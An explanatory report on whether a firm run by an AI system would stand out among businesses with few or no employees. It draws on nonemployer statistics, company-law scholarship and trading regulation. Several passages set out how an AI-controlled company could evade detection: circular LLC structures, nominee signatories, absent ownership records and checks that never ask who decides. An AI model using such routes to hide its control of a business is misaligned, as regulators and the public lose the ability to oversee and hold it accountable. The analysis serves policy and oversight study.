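# Firms with few or no employees, and whether an AI-run firm would stand out among them

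## Why would anyone expect a firm without staff to be noticed?

A firm without staff is a business that earns money but has nobody on its payroll. Such firms are common. The US Census Bureau, which calls them nonemployer businesses, counts tens of millions of them, most of them one person working alone. Other firms have few employees relative to their revenue because software does most of the work. Examples include a trading firm whose programs buy and sell shares all day, a four-person software company, and an online shop that forwards each order to a supplier. Such a firm is highly automated if people make its decisions. An AI-run firm is one in which an AI system makes the business decisions, regardless of which people are named in its paperwork.

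Some people expect that an AI-run firm could not go unnoticed for long, because it would have revenue and no staff. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Tax authorities, banks and auditors look for anomalies, meaning businesses whose figures do not fit together.
2. A firm with revenue and no staff is an anomaly.
3. An AI-run firm would have revenue and no staff.
4. So somebody would look into it and find that an AI runs it.

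People tend to assume this argument rather than write it down, but parts of it have published support. Step 1 is true. In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) gives banks lists of risk indicators, which are features of a customer that may point to crime and justify a closer look. FinCEN's guidance on shell companies, which have little or no real activity or assets, describes officers, shareholders and bank signatories who lend their names to a company while the real owner stays hidden. AI may also improve the searching. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists identifying tax evasion among the jobs of AI in government, though in a passage that mixes present uses with predictions.

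Step 2 has less support. The closest is a blog post for auditors, CA Monk's *Shell Company Red Flags*, which lists revenue far out of proportion to the number of employees as a warning sign. Citing data from the analytics company Moody's, the post puts the number of companies with such financial anomalies at 3.4 million. That figure weakens the argument as much as it supports it, because the flag is a reason to look at some of these companies, but nobody can look closely at them all.

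US authorities have also written to banks about payroll, but their concern was work that official records hide. Claims Journal's *Use of Shell Companies in Construction to Evade Taxes, Workers’ Comp* (2023) describes shell companies that pose as subcontractors so that builders can underbid competitors and avoid payroll taxes and insurance premiums. An advisory that FinCEN (2026) issued with the banking regulators concerns employers who unlawfully hire people who lack permission to work in the country. An AI-run firm with nobody at work would be nearly the opposite case, because its empty payroll would be accurate.

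### The reply

One objection is that many lawful firms with human owners also have revenue but no staff. If so, we cannot use that trait to identify the firms that an AI runs.

Legal scholars reached a related conclusion when they asked whether a company could exist with no human members. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from Bitcoin, which lets a program receive and spend money without a bank account. Such a program could, for example, sell file storage and pay for its own computing. Bayern proposed giving it legal standing through a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US form of company, whose founder arranges for it to have no members. The company could own property, sign contracts and hire a lawyer, and the software would control its actions. Bayern also pointed out that little prevented software from moving money.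 Automated trading was already common, and nobody considered the trading software an owner, because the accounts were in the names of people and companies.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that the statutes Bayern relied on allow a company with no members, but accepts a variant Bayern also proposed, in which one person sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Bayern favored letting people experiment, but LoPucki thinks companies without human controllers would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy than other companies. LoPucki also writes that outsiders might find a company controlled by an algorithm "virtually indistinguishable" from one controlled by humans.

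LoPucki's reason is that either kind of company can hire people. Employees and agents can open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court for a company whose decisions they do not make. An AI-run firm may well have a payroll, then, which is an objection to step 3. The existence of lawful firms without staff is a separate objection, to step 2. Step 4 also looks doubtful, because an investigator who opens a file on a firm with revenue and no staff is probably looking for unpaid tax or laundered money. If the tax is paid and the money is legitimate, the investigator may never ask who makes the decisions.

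LoPucki would look for a firm's owner rather than its staff. If governments made every company name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, a company with no human controller would have to admit that it had none or name somebody falsely. Investigators whom LoPucki cites say that front men usually confess when the police confront them. US law imposed no such duty when LoPucki wrote. He cited an experiment in which the political scientist J. C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to businesses that set up companies, and almost half of those businesses did not ask for proper identification. LoPucki concluded that a missing ownership record would arouse no suspicion, because so many other companies lacked one. The staffing argument has the same weakness, because many other firms have no staff. Congress has since passed an ownership-reporting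 law, cited in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from it.

Later writers on AI systems that earn money also focus on owners and identities. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own, with a digital certificate on everything the company does. *The Agent Economy* (2026) stresses that software has no legal status, so it needs a legal entity to sponsor it before it can use a bank, and that even behind a shell company it still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), Fagan asks how a state could tax an automated business whose owner nobody can trace, but does not consider this a significant problem today because owners typically identify themselves and take the profits.

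These last two observations give some reason to expect that such a firm would be discovered, because someone usually has to sign for it and someone usually collects the money. But an investigator who followed either trail would find a person, just as they would in a human-run firm.

### Automating the work and automating the decisions

Much of the trouble with the argument is that it treats automating a firm's work and automating its decisions as the same thing. A firm automates its work when software does what employees used to do, such as answering customers or placing orders. It automates its decisions when software chooses what to sell, at what price, whom to hire and what to do with the profits. Headcount is a rough measure of how much work a firm has automated, but it doesn't show whether software makes the decisions.

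In an example from Bayern, software runs a network of vending machines and pays people to install and fill them once it has checked their work. That firm could have fifty people working for it and no human manager. A trading firm, by contrast, might have two owners and a room full of servers, where software places every order but the owners decide which strategies to run and how much to risk. Anyone judging by headcount would wrongly pick the trading firm as the AI-run one.

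Job titles are not a much better guide to who runs a firm. *Algorithms as Legal Entities* describes VITAL, an algorithm that held a seat on a company's board but was widely considered a gimmick because it only gave advice and humans made the real decisions. The same article describes an LLC that binds itself to carry out whatever an algorithm decides, which makes the humans who sign for the company a formality.

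Andres Knobel, who studies company ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, distinguishes companies that use automation from companies that an AI controls. In *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*, he gives the example of a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another. He argues that the person who set those prices still controls the company, and that an AI controls it only when the system decides with substantial autonomy, in ways that even its developers cannot always predict. By that test, Fagan's main example, a newsletter that a program compiles and sends out on fixed instructions, is a highly automated firm with an absent owner. So are many of the online businesses run by purely algorithmic rules that *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted. Fagan argues that corporations have kept human managers because circumstances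 change in ways that no rule covers. That argument holds for fixed rules but has less force against an AI system that can adapt.

LoPucki is stricter still and counts an algorithm as in control only if no human takes part in the decisions. Yet control can shift without any change in a firm's formal records. In *(How) Could an AI become an independent economic agent?*, a forum thread opened by Mati_Roy (2020), a commenter called ofer described a company whose AI system manages its resources in ways that nobody there understands. The company must follow the system blindly to stay competitive. It might have thousands of employees, and its payroll would look the same after the AI took control as before.

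### Employees, contractors and owners

Headcount is not even a reliable count of the people who work for a firm, because it can leave out contractors. Employees are on the payroll, so the firm withholds tax from their wages and labor law applies. Contractors are people or firms paid for work without being on the payroll. *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, from the Swiss business school IMD, notes that US contractors lack protections that employees have under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, such as a minimum wage. This gives firms a reason to prefer contractors even when they aren't automating any work.

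The owners of an LLC taxed as a partnership are not its employees, even if they work there full time. They take shares of the profit. In a corporation, an owner who manages the business is normally an employee and draws wages, which appear on tax forms as officer's compensation. The same is true in an S corporation, a US company whose profits are taxed on its owners' personal returns.

Suppose two people own a design business through an LLC taxed as a partnership and give the work they don't do themselves to 48 freelancers. They can truthfully say that the business has no employees, that it has two people in it, or that fifty people work on its projects. If they chose to have the LLC taxed as a corporation and paid themselves wages, the number of employees on its payroll would rise from zero to two, though everyone would still do the same work.

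The shopping app nate shows how payroll figures can mislead. Its makers marketed it as using AI to complete purchases with a single tap. According to allegations summarized by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the app relied heavily on contractors in the Philippines and Romania who did the work by hand. Dividing nate's revenue by its payroll would have left those contractors out.

Several US records show headcount or payroll, and they go to different readers.

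| Record | What it shows | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly payroll tax return (Form 941) | Number of employees in one pay period, total wages, tax withheld | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority |
| Wage statement (Form W-2) | One employee's wages for the year | The employee, the Social Security Administration, the IRS |
| Contractor statement (Form 1099-NEC) | A year's payments to one contractor, above a minimum | The contractor, the IRS |
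| Company tax return (Form 1120 or 1120-S) | Wages and officer's compensation in dollars, with no headcount | The IRS |
| Listed company's annual report (Form 10-K) | Number of employees, where material | Anyone |

A firm that has never had employees files no payroll return, so the IRS can notice the missing payroll only if it sees that the firm's tax return shows revenue. The firm usually needs no contractor statement for contractors who live and work abroad, like those in the nate case. A bank doesn't see these private records unless it asks its customer for them, and only listed companies have to publish their number of employees.

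### Three meanings of "accepted"

The claim that the authorities already accept firms without staff can mean that such firms are lawful, that officials know about them and tolerate them, or that nobody has ever examined them.

A firm is lawful if no rule forbids its form or requires it to have staff. A one-person company, whose owner is its only worker, plainly qualifies. The law is less settled for companies with no human in control. Bayern (2019) thinks they are already possible and that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent them, but lawyers still dispute the details, and LoPucki has doubts about companies without members.

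An authority tolerates a firm when it knows what the firm is and lets it carry on. Financial regulators tolerate algorithmic trading, which they know about and have written rules for. *The Capitalist Agent*, a forum post about AI systems that earn money, predicts that governments would also leave AI-run businesses alone for the tax income, though the media might expose them and politicians might pretend to want regulation. This is guesswork, but the original argument skips the possibility that somebody notices the firm and nothing happens.

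Many firms have never had to pass a test. Knobel writes in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), published in ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in financial crime, that "Humanless companies may already exist, but there may be no one checking this." LoPucki had earlier formed a Delaware corporation whose founding document stated that it would have no board of directors and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware granted the charter, later accepted an annual tax report that named no director, and continued to list the company as in good standing. LoPucki treats the charter as evidence that the arrangement is lawful. It may be lawful, but the state's acceptance of a filing is weak evidence of what a court or an examiner would decide. Most firms without staff are probably in a similar position, in that they are lawful and no official has ever asked who does the work.

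## How many businesses already have no employees, and how large are they?

Nearly four in five business establishments in the United States have no employees. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 30,427,808 of these nonemployer establishments in 2023, the latest year in its May 2026 overview of small business, up from 29,811,495 in 2022. An establishment is a single place of business, so a chain of ten shops counts ten times, while somebody who works alone usually counts once. The share without employees rises to about five in six if one counts businesses instead of places, based on the Census Bureau's (2025) total of 36.4 million businesses with and without employees in 2023.

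These businesses account for a much smaller share of the money. They took in about $1.8 trillion in 2023, which the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) equates to 6.4% of gross domestic product. That comparison overstates their share, because receipts include what a business spends on goods it resells and gross domestic product does not. Nonemployers took in under 4% of the about $50 trillion that all US businesses received.

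The number of nonemployers has grown by an average of 2.7% a year since 2012, compared with 1.1% for employers. Automation probably explains little of this growth. In 2023, transportation and warehousing added 202,407 nonemployer establishments, about a third of the net increase, and taxi and limousine services alone added nearly 122,000. Self-employed drivers have no payroll because they do all the work themselves.

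### How the Census Bureau makes the count

According to the Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology*, the Bureau identifies businesses without employees mainly from the income tax returns they file with the IRS, rather than by asking owners whether they have staff. Businesses whose records show no paid employees go into a pool of possible nonemployers, and the Bureau then removes those it thinks don't belong. The largest group it removes is branches of big companies that had not been linked to their parent in its register. It also drops businesses with receipts under $1,000 (under $1 in construction), which may be hobbies, and leaves out whole industries, including farming and investment funds.

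The remaining count still includes some businesses where people other than the owners work every day. A professional employer organization becomes the legal employer of its clients' workers for payroll purposes and leases them back to the clients. A client that leases its entire workforce this way has a payroll of zero. The Bureau cannot reliably find such clients, and it says that employers wrongly left in the count are the main source of error.

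In a few industries, the Bureau assumes that no business can operate without employees. If a hospital in the pool has no payroll, the Bureau moves it to a category of outpatient health care. It reclassifies a new-car dealer as a used-car dealer, and a railroad as a business that provides services to railroads. So at least one government office treats a missing payroll as an anomaly for some kinds of business. But the office produces statistics, and it responds by correcting the industry code, which in most cases the taxpayer chose.

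### How large they are

Most nonemployer businesses are tiny. The breakdown below uses 2023 Census figures reproduced by altLINE, which lends to small businesses against their unpaid invoices.

| Yearly receipts | Establishments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 22,971,578 | 75.5% |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 3,425,808 | 11.3% |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | 2,609,855 | 8.6% |
| $250,000 to $499,999 | 891,905 | 2.9% |
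| $500,000 to $999,999 | 411,602 | 1.4% |
| Over $1 million | 117,060 | 0.4% |

The average is $57,611, but three-quarters of them take in less than $50,000. Legal form makes a large difference. Sole proprietorships, which are people trading without a separate company, average $40,352, while partnerships and corporations average more than $160,000. (The corporations include S corporations that report no officer's compensation, which is a tax question in its own right.)

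Only about one in 260 US nonemployers, or businesses with no payroll, has receipts above $1 million. Such a business is unusual, but there are 117,060 of them, so it is hard to call any one conspicuous. An investigator who wanted to examine them all would start without knowing which ones use AI.

Among nonemployers, wholesalers have the highest average receipts, at $135,845, followed by real estate businesses at $108,586. A wholesaler's receipts include the full price of goods it bought from someone else, and a landlord can collect rent on an expensive building without hiring anyone. The information sector, which includes software publishing, averages $44,848, well below the average for all nonemployers, so high receipts without staff don't particularly suggest a software business.

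### The upper limit on receipts

The figure of 117,060 depends on a rule that removes some of the largest businesses. The Bureau sets a maximum for receipts in each industry and excludes any business above it from the nonemployer tables, assuming that the business has employees and is already in the employer statistics. The maximum is higher in industries such as investment and entertainment, where large receipts without staff are plausible, than for restaurants, which are unlikely to make millions in sales without a paid cook or waiter.

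The Census Bureau used to apply strict limits, removing any corporation or partnership with receipts over $1 million, or over $2 million in service industries. It would have left a two-partner wholesale business with $1.5 million in sales and no payroll out of the table, even if the business's tax return was accurate.

The Bureau revised the limits in 2009 and again for 2022. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), an essay from the economics team at the payments company Stripe, says the Bureau raised them the second time because some people working alone were making substantial revenue and did not seem to be hiring. The number of nonemployers in the higher revenue classes then "skyrocketed".

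The top row of the table is therefore probably missing some businesses that truly have no employees. We can't say how many, because the current methodology gives neither the dollar limits nor the number of businesses removed. A firm with $300 million in receipts, two owners and no payroll might be included or left out, depending on its industry. If the Bureau removes it, it may not appear in the employer statistics either, since those cover businesses with paid employees. The row may also include businesses that do have workers, because some of the 117,060 may be companies that lease their whole workforce.

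Average revenue is also hard to compare across years. altLINE reports that average nonemployer revenue rose 17.5% between 2020 and 2023, but the Bureau changed its limits during that period, and including more large businesses raises the average even if no business earns more. The Bureau advises against treating the yearly figures as a time series. The total number of nonemployers is less affected, because so few businesses are near the limits.

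The old limits are the closest thing in these statistics to the belief that a firm with revenue and no staff must be an anomaly. For years, when a business had high receipts and no payroll, the Bureau automatically concluded that it must have employees somewhere. The Bureau changed the rule after finding enough exceptions. That is some evidence against the second step of the argument for detection, and it dates from 2022, before most of the current AI tools existed.

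### Whether large one-person businesses are becoming more common

More recent evidence comes from Stripe, which processes online payments and can see what its customers take in. Thousands of one-person businesses on the platform have revenue above $1 million, according to a Stripe analysis reported by the Wall Street Journal and summarized in Chinese in iFeng's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026). Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with revenue above $10 million tripled.

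These increases are large, but they don't translate directly into a count for the whole economy. Stripe's data cover only businesses that use Stripe, and some of the growth may come from existing businesses that joined the platform. It is also unclear how well anyone can identify a one-person business from payment data, since a founder who pays ten contractors could easily look like one who works alone. Tedeschi and colleagues write that Stripe cannot tell solo owners from employers among the businesses that sign up, so the counts must rely on some other way to separate them.

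*Not So Solo*, by the payroll company Gusto, estimates that US businesses without employees pay contractors about $72.3 billion a year. That would be roughly 4% of their receipts. Gusto extended its findings to all 30 million or so nonemployers, so the total is reliable only if the rest behave like the ones it studied.

The revenue gap is widening between a small group of solo founders and the many whose businesses earn very little. Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* looks at companies that a single founder set up through Atlas, Stripe's service for forming companies. In 2025, the median company's revenue in its first six months was 23% lower than a year earlier, while revenue at the top tenth rose 19%. Four years ago, founders in the top tenth made about 34 times as much as the median founder in their first six months, and by 2025 they made 61 times as much.

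Applications to start a business show a similar shift away from hiring. The Census Bureau uses a statistical model to predict which new applicants will hire workers within two years, based on details such as industry and whether the applicant plans to pay wages. Tedeschi and colleagues report that total applications began climbing again in late 2024, while those from likely employers stayed fairly stable. iFeng cites a breakdown by Taylor Bowley, an economist at the Bank of America Institute. Over the past year, applications grew fastest in the information sector, by nearly 45%, and the share of applicants planning to hire also fell most there.

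An application only shows that someone intends to start a business, though, and many of these businesses will never trade. *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) reports that solo filings have doubled since 2019 but the number of full-time owners has stayed flat. If both figures are right, much of the boom consists of side businesses and filings that never become working businesses.

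A surge of new businesses with no staff might also be a surge of fraud, as happened in 2020, when the US government offered small-business loans through the Paycheck Protection Program. The program required little more than a tax identification number, which gave people a reason to register businesses they never meant to run. Tedeschi and colleagues argue that the current rise is different because no comparable subsidy exists. Registrations have also risen abroad since 2017, by roughly 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France. Among businesses that joined Stripe in 2025, the share that took in $1 million within a year was about 30% higher than among those that joined in 2023.

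That last comparison also includes businesses with employees, so it is weaker evidence about those without them. Still, many empty registrations would have lowered the figure, and it rose. Fraud seems unlikely to explain most of the increase, though it could explain some of it.

AI's contribution to the increase is less certain. In the Hoover Institution's *ai powered business formation*, an economist presents preliminary evidence that solo businesses are forming faster in the sectors and occupations most exposed to AI. Rembrand Koning, who studies entrepreneurship at Harvard Business School, told the Journal that a weak job market is also pushing people to start businesses. Both explanations could easily be true, and both would apply to technology workers.

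### Listed entities with no employees

Some of the largest entities without employees are listed on stock exchanges and have no employees by design. An externally managed real estate investment trust owns buildings or mortgages and hires an outside firm to run them. A business development company lends to or invests in smaller companies, often advised by an outside investment firm. A commodity or bitcoin trust holds gold or bitcoin so investors can own a share without storing it themselves.

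In each case the people who do the work are on another firm's payroll. The manager of a property trust employs the staff who choose the buildings, arrange the loans and keep the accounts. The trust pays the manager a fee, often based on the size of the trust's assets or equity. Such a trust usually has a board of directors, whose members are not employees. A bitcoin trust takes even less work. Its sponsor, the firm that set it up, arranges for a custodian to hold the coins and an administrator to calculate their value. If the trust holds $10 billion in bitcoin and the sponsor charges 0.25% a year, the sponsor receives $25 million a year.

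Revenue per employee cannot be calculated for such an entity because it has no employees, yet this causes no alarm. The entity discloses in its annual report who manages it and on what terms, and an outside auditor checks its accounts. Securities regulators allow the arrangement under set rules, as they do algorithmic trading.

These entities are poor models for an AI-run firm in one respect. A regulator who wants to know who makes a property trust's decisions can find the name of its manager, a firm with human staff. Regulators accept that the trust has no employees partly because this manager is responsible for it. An AI-run firm could also have an outside manager on paper, but regulators would then need to know who makes the manager's decisions.

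Few of these entities are counted in the 30.4 million. The Census Bureau leaves funds, trusts and other financial vehicles out of its nonemployer tables, and the older version of its method removed mutual fund income because people generally don't think of it as nonemployer business income. The official count therefore mostly covers people working for themselves, and it omits many of the entities that most often have large sums of money and no employees.

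### Governments that promote one-person companies

Chinese officials are paying to create more one-person companies. In June 2026, the national government issued an action plan that called for faster development of AI-powered one-person companies, according to *China's "city of the future" builds hub for AI-powered one-person companies* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. In October, the government issued proposals for new kinds of employment and entrepreneurship in AI.

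Much of the support reaches founders through "communities", shared workspaces with services attached. Their number rose from 95 at the start of 2026 to 618 by the middle of the year, according to People's Daily Online's *Hangzhou sees rise of AI-driven one-person companies* (2026). Xinhua's *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026) puts the number at more than 800, in 94 cities, by the end of August. The reports differ slightly on how many provinces have one, so their figures may not all measure the same thing.

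What a founder gets depends on the city:

- In Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, the offer includes cheap computing and three years of free rent, as Wang (2026), in *China's One-Person Economy*, reports.
- A community in Hefei provides free office space and helps its members find orders, according to Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond sci-fi*.
- Xiongan, a new city south of Beijing, sells computing power on demand and has a small seed fund. Visiting accountants and lawyers help with bookkeeping and contracts.
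- In Chongqing a community persuaded four leading companies to split large projects into smaller assignments, which a platform then matched with its members. One founder won four of them, worth about 300,000 yuan in total.

These accounts come from state media, which have reasons to make the programs look successful, so they are better evidence of what the government wants than of how many companies have resulted. The communities in Hefei and Xiongan have each attracted a little over 30 companies. If that is typical, 800 communities would hold about 24,000, which is a small number for a country of China's size. Many founders are also still testing whether anyone will buy what they offer, including 52.4% of the more than 1,500 entrepreneurs surveyed by a Hangzhou community.

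Zhao and Zhang cite a report that China had more than 16 million one-person limited liability companies in June 2025, or 27.4% of all its enterprises. Under Chinese company law, such a company has a single shareholder but may employ any number of people. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many companies have no staff, and it isn't comparable with the US count of nonemployers. Zhao and Zhang also use the newer label loosely, applying it to very small teams as well as to people working alone.

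Some of the companies in these programs come close to automating decisions as well as work. Xinhua describes one founder in Xiongan, the only human at his firm, whose AI "employees" write copy, design images and edit video while a central system "oversees coordination and decision-making". That description may overstate what the system does, and it may be ordinary scheduling software. But the city supports such firms, and nothing in Xinhua's account suggests that officials check how much the founder still decides.

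At least one Chinese licensing rule blocks companies that have too few people. An entrepreneur told Xinhua that when he applied for a license to provide commercial internet information services, the local communications administration wanted proof that three people in charge had paid social insurance through the company for at least a month. Someone working alone would have to hire two more people before applying. This is only one applicant's experience with one local office, but it shows that an authority can notice missing staff when a license requires them. The requirement would stop an ordinary one-person company, but not a company with three insured managers who left every decision to an AI system.

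## What do regulators ask of trading firms whose decisions are made by software?

US and EU regulators let software decide what to buy and sell, as long as identifiable people approve the software, watch it trade and answer for what it does. Their main rules on algorithmic trading set no minimum number of employees, but they assume that a firm has some, so they are weak support for the argument that regulators already accept firms without staff.

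### How an algorithmic trading firm works

Many of the largest algorithmic trading firms are market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same security all day and earn the small difference between their two prices. The software works in a loop:

1. Data arrives. The firm's programs receive the prices and orders that exchanges publish. Some firms add messier sources such as satellite images, and McMurray, in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, describes how they use large language models to find anything useful in them.
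2. A statistical model estimates what the security is worth.
3. Software turns the estimate into orders. If the estimate for a share is $50.00, it might offer to buy 100 shares at $49.99 and to sell 100 at $50.01.
4. A risk check compares each order with limits that people set in advance, and blocks any order that is too large or too far from the market price.
5. The exchange matches the order with somebody else's. The model takes account of the firm's new position, and the loop starts again.

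A market maker earns $2 if it buys 100 shares from one trader at $49.99 and sells them to another at $50.01. Optiver, a market maker founded in Amsterdam, makes more than 10 million trades a day. Its trading income for 2025 comes to less than €2 a trade, assuming about 250 trading days.

Approving those trades by hand would take about 350 people, each approving one per second for eight hours a day. Instead, people choose the models, decide how much money to risk, set the limits, watch the results and switch a program off if it goes wrong. Because people still make these decisions, the firm is highly automated rather than AI-run.

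McMurray reports that when a trading firm buys more processors for machine learning, it usually hires more machine learning staff too, so more computing doesn't necessarily mean fewer employees.

### Revenue per employee

Jane Street, a New York trading firm, had $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025 and only 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Optiver reports €4,556 million of net trading income and 2,233 full-time employees for the same year. The division gives:

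- Jane Street: $39.6 billion ÷ 3,500 = about $11.3 million per employee
- Optiver: €4,556 million ÷ 2,233 = about €2.0 million per employee

Sen reports for Reuters that two rivals, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities, had 2025 trading revenue of about $12.3 billion and $12.2 billion respectively. Hudson River would match Jane Street's revenue per employee if it had about 1,090 employees.

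All of these revenue figures except Optiver's come from unnamed people who knew the firms' confidential results. So an outsider trying to identify suspicious firms by revenue per employee would often have no reliable revenue figure.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much work software does. Jane Street earned $15.5 billion of its revenue in the last three months of the year, and Bloomberg adds that its profits were lifted by the rising value of its stakes in private companies, which have little to do with automated trading. Trading revenue also differs from ordinary sales because it is roughly a firm's trading gains minus its losses. A market maker that buys shares for $1 billion and sells them for $1.0001 billion reports $100,000 of revenue.

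Market conditions can quickly change a trading firm's revenue per employee. Davies (2026), in *Morning Coffee*, reports that Hudson River's revenue rose 74% in the first nine months of 2026, in a year when choppy markets suited market makers. Unless its staff grew as fast, its revenue per employee rose without any change in who made the decisions. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) reports that the combined revenue of trading firms that aren't banks rose 45% to $114 billion in 2025. A regulator who treated a sudden rise in revenue per employee as suspicious would probably have had to investigate much of the industry.

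### The US market access rule

US rules focus on what a firm's software can do to the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar electronic market, or that let customers trade through their connection.

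The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires such a broker to have automatic controls on orders before they reach the market. The controls must reject an order that would take the broker or one of its customers over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is outside a sensible range or they appear to be duplicates. The rule gives no figures, so the broker chooses the limits.

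The rule mentions people in only a few places. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review its controls at least once a year. Its chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

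The broker keeps this certificate in its own records, so the SEC would normally see it only when it examines the firm. But a chief executive who signs it can't easily claim later that someone else was responsible for the trading system.

The rule sets no minimum number of employees for a broker. A firm with a handful of employees or with thousands could comply if its controls worked, and could break the rule if they didn't.

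### Registering the people who design algorithms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokers, looks more directly at the people who make the software. In April 2016, the SEC approved FINRA's plan to register the people at its member firms who are mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing a trading algorithm, along with their day-to-day supervisors (SEC, 2016). Both groups must pass the same exam as conventional traders and keep up their training.

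The order gives the example of a head trader who describes a strategy to a lead developer, whose team then writes the code. The head trader and the lead developer both register, but a junior programmer on the team usually does not. If one person designs the strategy, writes the code and directs later changes, that person alone registers as the designer. FINRA's example could describe a one-person trading firm, and some forecasters expect the first one-person billion-dollar company to be a firm of this kind.

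FINRA's general membership rules come closer to setting a minimum number of people. They usually require a firm to have two registered principals, who are its senior supervisors, but make exceptions for one-person firms and for small firms that trade their own money.

The 2016 order assumes that people design algorithms, and it doesn't discuss strategies that an AI system writes for itself. FINRA might treat these like software from outside suppliers. When a firm buys a finished algorithm and leaves it largely unchanged, nobody at the firm has to register as its designer, but someone must monitor its performance, and that person must register. By the same reasoning, a firm whose AI system wrote its strategies might have no registered designer but would still need a registered person to monitor them.

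The registered person wouldn't have to make the firm's decisions. FINRA knows from the registration that someone qualified is responsible for an algorithm, but not how much that person influences the firm's choices.

FINRA's 2021 guidance, *Market Access*, also includes a question for "highly automated firms" about how they manage their technology. The guidance treats automation as a reason to ask about controls and does not suggest that a small staff is a problem in itself.

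### The EU's staffing rule

EU law comes closest to forbidding trading firms without staff. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to "employ a sufficient number of staff" with the skills to manage their trading systems. These employees must understand the algorithms, the strategies behind them, how to test and monitor them, and the firm's legal duties.

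RTS 6 gives no number, and many of its requirements depend on the size and complexity of the firm's business. A small firm with one simple strategy would need fewer people than Jane Street. But zero is hard to describe as sufficient, because the regulation also gives people specific jobs:

| Task | Who must do it |
|---|---|
| Approve a new algorithm or a substantial update | A person whom senior management has chosen |
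| Watch trading as it happens | The trader in charge, the risk management staff or an independent risk control function |
| Restart a strategy that has reached its limit on repeated trades | A designated member of staff |
| Release an order that the risk checks have blocked | A designated individual, after risk management has verified it |
| Approve the yearly report on the firm's trading systems | Senior management |
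| Be reachable by regulators and exchanges at any time | Staff who monitor trading as it happens |

One person could do several of these jobs, but probably not all of them. RTS 6 requires a firm to separate its trading desks from the people who control risk and check compliance, so that nobody can hide unauthorized trades. An independent monitor must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge what the trader does. The regulation also aims to reduce a firm's dependence on any single person.

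These people don't all have to be employees of the firm. A firm may pay an outside company to do its compliance work, and the independent monitor may also come from outside. An EU trading firm might therefore have very few employees and still have enough people responsible for its trading, as long as it kept some skilled staff.

Before using an algorithm, the firm must test it in a system separate from the one it trades with. The firm must limit how many securities the algorithm can trade, how large its orders and positions can become, and how many markets it can reach. Once a year, the firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months.

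While the software is trading, alerts must reach the monitoring staff within five seconds of a problem. The firm must be able to immediately cancel all its outstanding orders on every market, an ability the regulation calls "kill functionality". To do this, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. It must also record who made each important change to the software and who approved it.

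These records would help an investigator find out who is in charge, because they name the people who approved the firm's algorithms. They can't show whether those people understood what they approved.

The United Kingdom copied *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) into its own law when it left the EU.

### What supervisors expect when a firm uses AI

Supervisors now treat automated decisions as normal. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. The law firm CMS's client summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, qualifies this, noting that many investment firms have no direct connection to a market.

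ESMA also counts a trade as algorithmic if a computer has set the price, timing or quantity, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. Unlike LoPucki's test for control, ESMA's depends on what the software determined rather than on whether a human took part.

The briefing isn't binding, but it tells national regulators what to look for when a firm uses AI. Neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it mentions AI specifically, so ESMA applies their existing requirements:

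- Compliance staff need a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. The firm must therefore be able to explain how AI affects the decisions they make.
- Retraining a machine learning model may count as a material change, which means that the firm should consider testing it again. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.
- A firm that buys its algorithm from somebody else remains fully responsible for it, and must be able to stop it without the supplier's consent.

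The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for now. It doesn't classify AI-based trading as high risk, the category with the strictest obligations, though the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

Explaining the software may be the hardest requirement to meet. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable in the way ESMA expects. If so, some human-run firms would struggle to meet the requirement too. If a supervisor found that nobody at a firm could explain its trading model, that would be a good reason to intervene, but it would not show that an AI ran the firm.

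### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

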